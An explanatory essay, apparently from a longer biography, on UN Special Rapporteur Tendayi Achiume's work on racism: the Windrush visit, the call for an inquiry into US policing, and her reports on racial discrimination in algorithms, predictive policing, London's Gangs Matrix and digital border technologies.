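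A government spokesperson emphasised Achiume's praise for British law on direct and indirect discrimination, and repeated the prime minister's position that society must change any ethnic disparities it could not explain. Rudd's successor, Sajid Javid, had already disowned the phrase "hostile environment", but landlords and employers still had to do checks. Achiume published her full report in May 2019.

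It is hard to identify anything that changed because of the visit. Journalists, lawyers and the victims had exposed the scandal before she arrived. She added the argument that the scandal was a predictable result of the policy, and that Britain's treaty obligations therefore required it to change the policy as well as compensate the people it had wronged.

### The call for an inquiry into American policing

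In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the world. Floyd's relatives and hundreds of organisations asked the Human Rights Council to act, and African governments secured an urgent debate, a procedure the Council rarely uses.

On 16 June, the day before the debate opened, Achiume published an article in the online journal *Just Security* calling for a UN commission of inquiry on systemic racism and law enforcement in the United States. A commission of inquiry, the most serious kind of investigation the Council can order, has its own staff, gathers evidence over months or years, and may identify the people responsible. The Council had set up such commissions for countries like Syria and Burundi, but never for the United States.

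An early draft resolution from the African states would have done so. The United States had left the Council in 2018 but lobbied against the proposal, and several of its allies objected to singling out one country. On 19 June the Council adopted a weaker text by consensus. In it, the Council condemned the killing and asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to report on systemic racism and police violence against Africans and people of African descent everywhere.

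The wider scope was defensible, since police racism exists outside the United States too and Achiume had argued for years that racial injustice crosses borders. But a worldwide report by one office could not investigate American police departments as deeply as a dedicated commission could.

The weaker text did lead the Council to create a more lasting body, a panel of three experts on racism in law enforcement, after the High Commissioner reported in 2021. The panel, whose remit was again worldwide, visited the United States in 2023. Its first chair was Yvonne Mokgoro, one of the two South African judges for whom Achiume had clerked.

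### From online hate to discriminatory systems

Achiume first addressed technology in her UN work when writing about the far right. Her 2018 report on populism included a paragraph on social media, in which she said there was "reason to believe" that new media had amplified nationalist populism. A separate report to the General Assembly that year (A/73/312), one of the reports on neo-Nazism that her mandate required, was entirely about how neo-Nazi and related groups used digital technology. In it, she treated the internet mainly as a way for racists to recruit and spread their ideas, and discussed how governments and technology companies should respond.

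Human rights experts usually approached race and the internet this way at the time, and the approach leads quickly to a dispute about free speech. ICERD requires states to outlaw the spread of ideas based on racial superiority, a requirement that the United States in particular refuses to accept in full. The same dispute arose on the afternoon the Council appointed Achiume, when, according to UN Geneva's record, the United States and European governments objected to a resolution on racism partly because it might restrict expression.

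Over the next year and a half she turned to digital technology. She took part in a colloquium in Geneva in November 2018 and an expert meeting at UCLA in October 2019. The hosts at UCLA were the Promise Institute, which she then directed, and the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, whose co-founder Safiya Noble had written a well-known book on racism in search engines. Achiume also called publicly for submissions. The digital rights organisation Access Now (2020) responded that December, urging her to approach the subject through human rights law. Law school centres at Harvard and New York University contributed research.

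An unpaid expert needs this sort of help, and universities are well placed to give it. This help probably also influenced the result, since several of the scholars involved were already critics of the technology industry. Other UN experts had also been writing about new technologies and freedom of expression, privacy and poverty, but had not made racial equality their main subject.

Achiume's contribution was *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020), dated 18 June 2020, the day after the policing debate opened and the day before the Council's resolution. "Emerging digital technologies" is the UN reports' term for networked and predictive technologies, many of which use big data and artificial intelligence. She wrote that existing human rights work had concentrated on online hate and on racists' use of platforms to organise and raise money. She wanted to go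 "a step further" and examine how the technologies themselves affect people, such as when they help decide who gets a job or medical treatment.

This changes who might be responsible. If a neo-Nazi posts a threat, the author has a racist motive, and the company decides whether to remove the post. But a hiring program may reject most applicants from one ethnic group without anyone having a racist motive, including the people who built it. Hate speech law barely applies to such a program, but the word "effect" in ICERD's definition does cover it, at least in principle.

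Achiume had made that legal argument about citizenship rules in April 2018, months before her report on neo-Nazis online. So the structural approach was not new to her in 2020, although she had not yet applied it to technology in her UN reports. She still counted deliberate, prejudiced uses of technology among the forms of discrimination she described.

Achiume left migrants and refugees largely out of the June report because she planned a separate one on them. Access Now had already sent her evidence in May on surveillance and data collection at European and American borders, and experts met on the subject in June. The second report came out in November 2020 as A/75/590. Her C.V. describes it as a report to the Human Rights Council, but its number is from the General Assembly's series, and Access Now also describes it as a General Assembly report.

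In 2021, Achiume followed with a longer report for the Council, *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies* (Achiume, 2021). It examines digital borders, which rely on biometrics, databases, drones, automated decisions and similar tools. Sources date it to September or December 2021, because she prepared it for the Council's autumn session but the UN distributed the final document on 17 December. This time she drew on interviews with researchers, some of whom were migrants, refugees or stateless people, and on meetings hosted by the UCLA centres and two organisations that specialise in statelessness and border technology.

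## What her reports say about digital technology and race

In June 2020 Achiume applied ICERD, a treaty from the 1960s, to modern digital technologies. Because ICERD defines discrimination by the "purpose or effect" of unequal treatment, a system can be discriminatory even if its developer meant no harm.

### Direct, indirect and structural discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating people worse explicitly because of their race or origin. One clear example Achiume gives is Facebook's advertising tool, which used to let advertisers select particular "ethnic affinities" and hide housing advertisements from users in those groups.

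Indirect discrimination does not require intent. Paraguay, for example, introduced a digital employment system that worked only in Spanish, which fewer than half of the country's rural indigenous people speak. Officials may have just used the language they worked in, but the system still shut out many indigenous jobseekers.

Structural discrimination comes from laws, institutions and practices working together. In Achiume's American example, police patrol Black and Latino districts heavily and so record more crime there. Los Angeles fed ten years of such records into a program called PredPol, which predicted where crime would happen over the next 12 hours. Officers who follow the predictions go back to the same streets and record more crime. If they arrest someone, a court may use a risk score that counts earlier arrests, a parent's criminal record and a postcode. A person from a heavily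 policed district can therefore do worse at every stage even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

The categories can cover a wide range of cases. Achiume also classifies a project in India that would automate sanitation jobs as indirect discrimination. Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, hold most of these jobs and have few others open to them, so the loss would be serious. But caste prejudice confines them to sanitation work, and protecting those jobs would not change that.

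### The health-care algorithm

Many American hospitals give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This is expensive, so they use software to decide who should get it. Achiume's sentence on how badly one such algorithm served Black patients is garbled, but the 2019 study behind it is clear. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The selection worked like this:

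1. The algorithm took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs. It did not use race.
2. From these it predicted what the patient's care would cost in the following year.
3. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed.
4. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

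The problem is in step 3. The algorithm predicted spending well, as Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes for the gap, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, patients' mistrust of doctors, and doctors' bias.

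Accurately forecasting cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. Black patients at the cutoff for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

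Doctors made the final decision on many patients but corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

### The Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, introduced the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots. It listed suspected gang members and graded each one red, amber or green for the danger they posed or faced. Achiume reported that 78% of the people on it were Black, whereas by the police's own figures Black people made up 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since not all youth violence involves gangs, but the gap is still large.

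The rules for adding names to the list were loose. According to *Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024), officers needed two pieces of "verifiable intelligence" but had no clear guidance on what counted, and even victims of crime could be listed. The police shared the list with job centres, housing associations and colleges. One family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son left his gang, more than a year after he had died. Some people on the list said police had stopped and searched them 200 times, and others said up to 1,000.

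Achiume discussed the Matrix alongside predictive policing, but Ffrench and Whitfield call it "nothing more than a spreadsheet of names". The harm came from how officers chose the names and who else saw them, and better software would not have changed either.

In its defence, the Metropolitan Police cited an analysis of 7,000 people whose offending had risen before officers listed them and fell sharply afterwards. This is weak evidence that the list reduced offending, because if officers add people when their offending is at its worst, it will probably fall anyway.

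Ffrench's organisation UNJUST and the musician Awate Suleiman took the police to court in 2021. The police settled in November 2022, days before the hearing, and conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private life, but would not accept that it was racially discriminatory. They stopped using it on 13 February 2024 and deleted the data exactly a year later, as a Home Office minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Gangs* (2025).

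Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on particular offences and limits how long they stay on it. The police do not share it with other agencies. The claimants warned in Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) that they still expected the same discrimination. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people on it on 3 July 2026. Of these, 44.9% described themselves as Black and 14.9% did not state an ethnicity, while officers recorded 61.8% as Black. Both percentages for Black people are lower than the Matrix's 78%, but it is hard to say how much of the disparity has gone without knowing who commits the offences the new tool counts.

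### Is engineering enough?

Achiume argues that technology is never neutral, because it reflects the values and interests of the people who shape it. She cites a 2019 test of 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of which were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. A few companies and elite university laboratories build most large AI systems, and their staff are mostly white, affluent and male. Their products can discriminate even if no one involved has a racist motive, because a discriminatory product can still be profitable.

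She then argues that more accurate data and models will not "cure" the problem, because its causes are political, social and economic. She therefore wants governments to rely on binding law rather than on engineers or companies' own ethics codes, and calls corporate self-regulation "a mistake, and an abdication of State responsibility".

The claim about neutrality is convincing where someone has made an identifiable choice, such as predicting cost instead of illness, but less so as a reason to presume harm. Achiume worries about Prometea, a program that suggests rulings in simple cases in Buenos Aires, because judges approve 96% of its suggestions. The judges may be deferring to the program, or the cases, such as disputes about taxi licences, may be easy to decide. She accepts that nobody can know what effect Prometea has on minorities, but she still calls the risk high.

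The health-care study weakens her claim about better models. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the algorithm on different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The company that made the original then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The researchers concluded that "label biases", which come from what a system is trained to predict, "are fixable".

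A better model can therefore help a great deal, but Achiume could fairly reply that the new target didn't make anyone spend more on sick Black patients outside the programme, or remove the barriers that had kept their costs down. The repair also depended on luck, because outsiders rarely get to see a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and results together, and no law required this company to cooperate.

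The original algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, but it gave equally sick people from the two groups different scores. Engineering can't settle whether that was fair. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, and the people affected have a reasonable claim to take part in that decision.

Discrimination is harder to fix by technical means in policing than in health care. A hospital can check a cost prediction against blood tests and diagnoses, but police records of crime depend on where officers look, and there may be no independent measure to replace them. Achiume's scepticism about technical repairs is therefore much more convincing for policing. Her general claim is too broad, because better modelling can remove a good deal of discrimination when developers have a sound measure of what they care about and a reason to use it.

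### Remedies and racial data

Under Achiume's proposed remedies, public authorities would have to assess a system's effect on racial equality before adopting it, and involve marginalised groups in designing it. They could use only systems that outsiders can audit. If a technology's risks were too great, they would have to ban it until they had reduced those risks, as San Francisco did with its own departments' use of facial recognition.

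These measures also address the difficulty of proving discrimination. A person who suspects it usually has to prove it, but contracts and intellectual property law may keep the code secret, and sometimes even the programmers can't explain a result. An assessment before adoption would shift more of the work of investigating the system to the authority.

She asks for full reparation for people already harmed. In human rights law, this includes restoring what they lost, paying compensation, providing care, admitting responsibility and preventing a repeat. ICERD binds states, so governments would have to ensure that victims of discrimination by companies get a remedy. She also says that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Tencent should provide reparation. In the health-care case, a hospital could offer places to patients whom a corrected algorithm would have selected. Compensation would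 be much harder to work out, because nobody knows how each patient would have fared with the extra help.

All of this requires data on race. Obermeyer's team found the bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-identified race, which the algorithm did not use. Achiume therefore urges governments to publish statistics by race and ethnicity, and criticises European Union countries that forbid collecting them. She also opposes "colour-blind" systems, which may prevent an employer from carrying out affirmative action.

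Records that identify people by race or ethnicity can be dangerous. In her 2021 border report, Achiume recalls that Nazi Germany collected data on Jews to carry out the Holocaust, and that identity cards marking people as Tutsi helped the killers in Rwanda. Her safeguards include protecting people's privacy, letting them choose their own category, and giving them a say in how officials collect and store the data.

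These would help, but they don't fully resolve the conflict. An auditor may need to link race to individual records, and a later government could misuse the same link. It seems safest to keep the data with a body that has no power over the people it describes. Self-identification also affects the result, as the two sets of London figures show. Some of the difference between them, though, is probably because the officers' codes have no mixed category.

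When the Rohingya, a stateless minority from Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh, the registration system run by the government and UNHCR had an option for "Myanmar national" but not for "Rohingya". Achiume thought this erased their identity. Some refugees also feared that Myanmar would get their data. UNHCR told her that the refugees had been consulted on the wording and accepted it, and that they had consented to sharing data with Myanmar to verify their right to return.

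### What is different at the border

Achiume's 2020 report to the General Assembly and her longer 2021 report to the Human Rights Council focus on migrants, refugees and stateless people. She treats them separately because non-citizens have fewer legal protections and because immigration officials often have wide powers that courts cannot review. As a result, a foreigner may be unable to appeal an error that a citizen could challenge.

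Germany's asylum office used a program to convert Arabic names into the Latin alphabet. It succeeded for 85–90% of Iraqi and Syrian applicants but only 35% of those with names from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. A misspelled name can slow an asylum claim or lead officials to accuse the applicant of lying. The disparity is a fairly clear case of indirect discrimination, though engineers could presumably reduce it.

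Achiume also objects to experiments on people who cannot refuse. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, which questioned travellers and scanned their faces for signs of lying, and tested it in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The science behind it is doubtful. In Jordan, refugees had to submit to iris scans to get food, and Achiume argues that "consent cannot be given freely when the alternative is starvation". Most of those interviewed at the Azraq camp were uncomfortable with the scans but felt they couldn't refuse if they wanted to eat.

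UNHCR replied that its policy required safeguards so refugees could get help without biometrics where necessary. This policy would answer much of the objection if camp staff applied it and refugees knew about it. Achiume judged that UNHCR had done more about discrimination than the International Organization for Migration, another UN body, but still had significant work to do in practice. She wanted independent oversight of both agencies.

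Some governments also disputed the criticisms. Canada said that it used automation only to assist human decisions, and only for certain applications. Mexico's migration institute denied processing any biometric data, although campaigners had told Achiume that a US-funded programme was doing so in all of Mexico's migration stations.

Achiume's evidence is uneven. She says that "smart" surveillance on the border between the United States and Mexico increased migrant deaths, citing research that found deaths had more than doubled since it was introduced. Cameras and sensors could plausibly push people onto more dangerous routes. But deaths could also have risen because more people crossed or patrols increased, so the doubling alone doesn't show how many deaths the technology caused.

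Her main new recommendation was an immediate moratorium on buying, selling, transferring and using surveillance technology until robust safeguards were in place, with permanent bans on tools that could never meet human rights standards. The safeguards would include independent oversight, strict privacy law and full transparency. She did not say who would decide when they were good enough to end the moratorium.

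In *Digital Racial Borders*, her 2021 article based on the General Assembly report, Achiume goes further than she did at the UN, arguing that digital tools make racial borders more precise and extend their reach, while a reputation for neutrality hides what they do. She gives the example of American liberals, who protested against Donald Trump's border wall but largely accepted Joe Biden's plan for "smart" technology, which she thinks excludes the same people.

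She writes there that human rights law on its own can only mitigate unjust borders. She does not dismiss this, because stricter limits would save lives. But if the border is racially unjust, even a perfectly accurate face scanner would only help enforce the injustice. Readers who accept a state's right to control immigration can support her audits and impact assessments without accepting this conclusion.

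### Searching asylum seekers' phones

German law required asylum seekers without a valid passport to hand over their phones, laptops and fitness wristbands, along with their login details. The asylum office analysed the contents to check identity or nationality. About a quarter of attempts failed for technical reasons. Of the 21,505 phones the office read successfully in 2018 and 2019, only about 118, or 0.55%, raised a concern.

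These figures came to Achiume from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group that was campaigning against the searches. A low rate of suspicious results doesn't prove that the searches are useless, since officials could say that they deter lies or confirm true accounts. The stronger objection is that officials read thousands of people's private information, yet most of the reports from successful readings were unusable because the phones held too little data or the results were inconclusive.

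Whether the practice is racial discrimination is less clear. It affected some nationalities more than others, but since the International Court of Justice's ruling in Qatar's case, that alone probably does not make it racial discrimination under ICERD. In "Digital Racial Borders", Achiume argues that "asylum seeker" has in practice become a racial category in Europe, because most asylum seekers there are not white.

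On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled for an Afghan woman whose phone was searched in 2019, because officials had not first exhausted less intrusive ways of establishing her identity, according to DW's *German court rules search of refugee's phone was illegal* (2023). Palmiotto and Ozkul's *Like Handing My Whole Life Over* calls it a landmark ruling against routine phone searches at registration. As in London, the claimant won without a finding of racial discrimination.

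A law in force since February 2024 gave the authorities wider access to asylum seekers' data. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte believes this law circumvents the judgment. In June 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) supported a proposed formal warning to the asylum office under data protection law, again arguing that officials had less intrusive means available.

### Later work at the UN

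Other UN bodies have continued this work. In 2023 the UN human rights office and the University of Essex published *Digital Border Governance*, a study of how human rights law applies to border technology. Achiume's successor, Ashwini K.P., wrote a 2024 report for the Human Rights Council on artificial intelligence and racial discrimination. She too rejected the assumption that technology is neutral, and warned that predictive policing can carry past bias into the future. She asked governments to make human rights checks on AI legally binding, with explicit tests for racial bias, and to consider banning systems that pose unacceptable risks.
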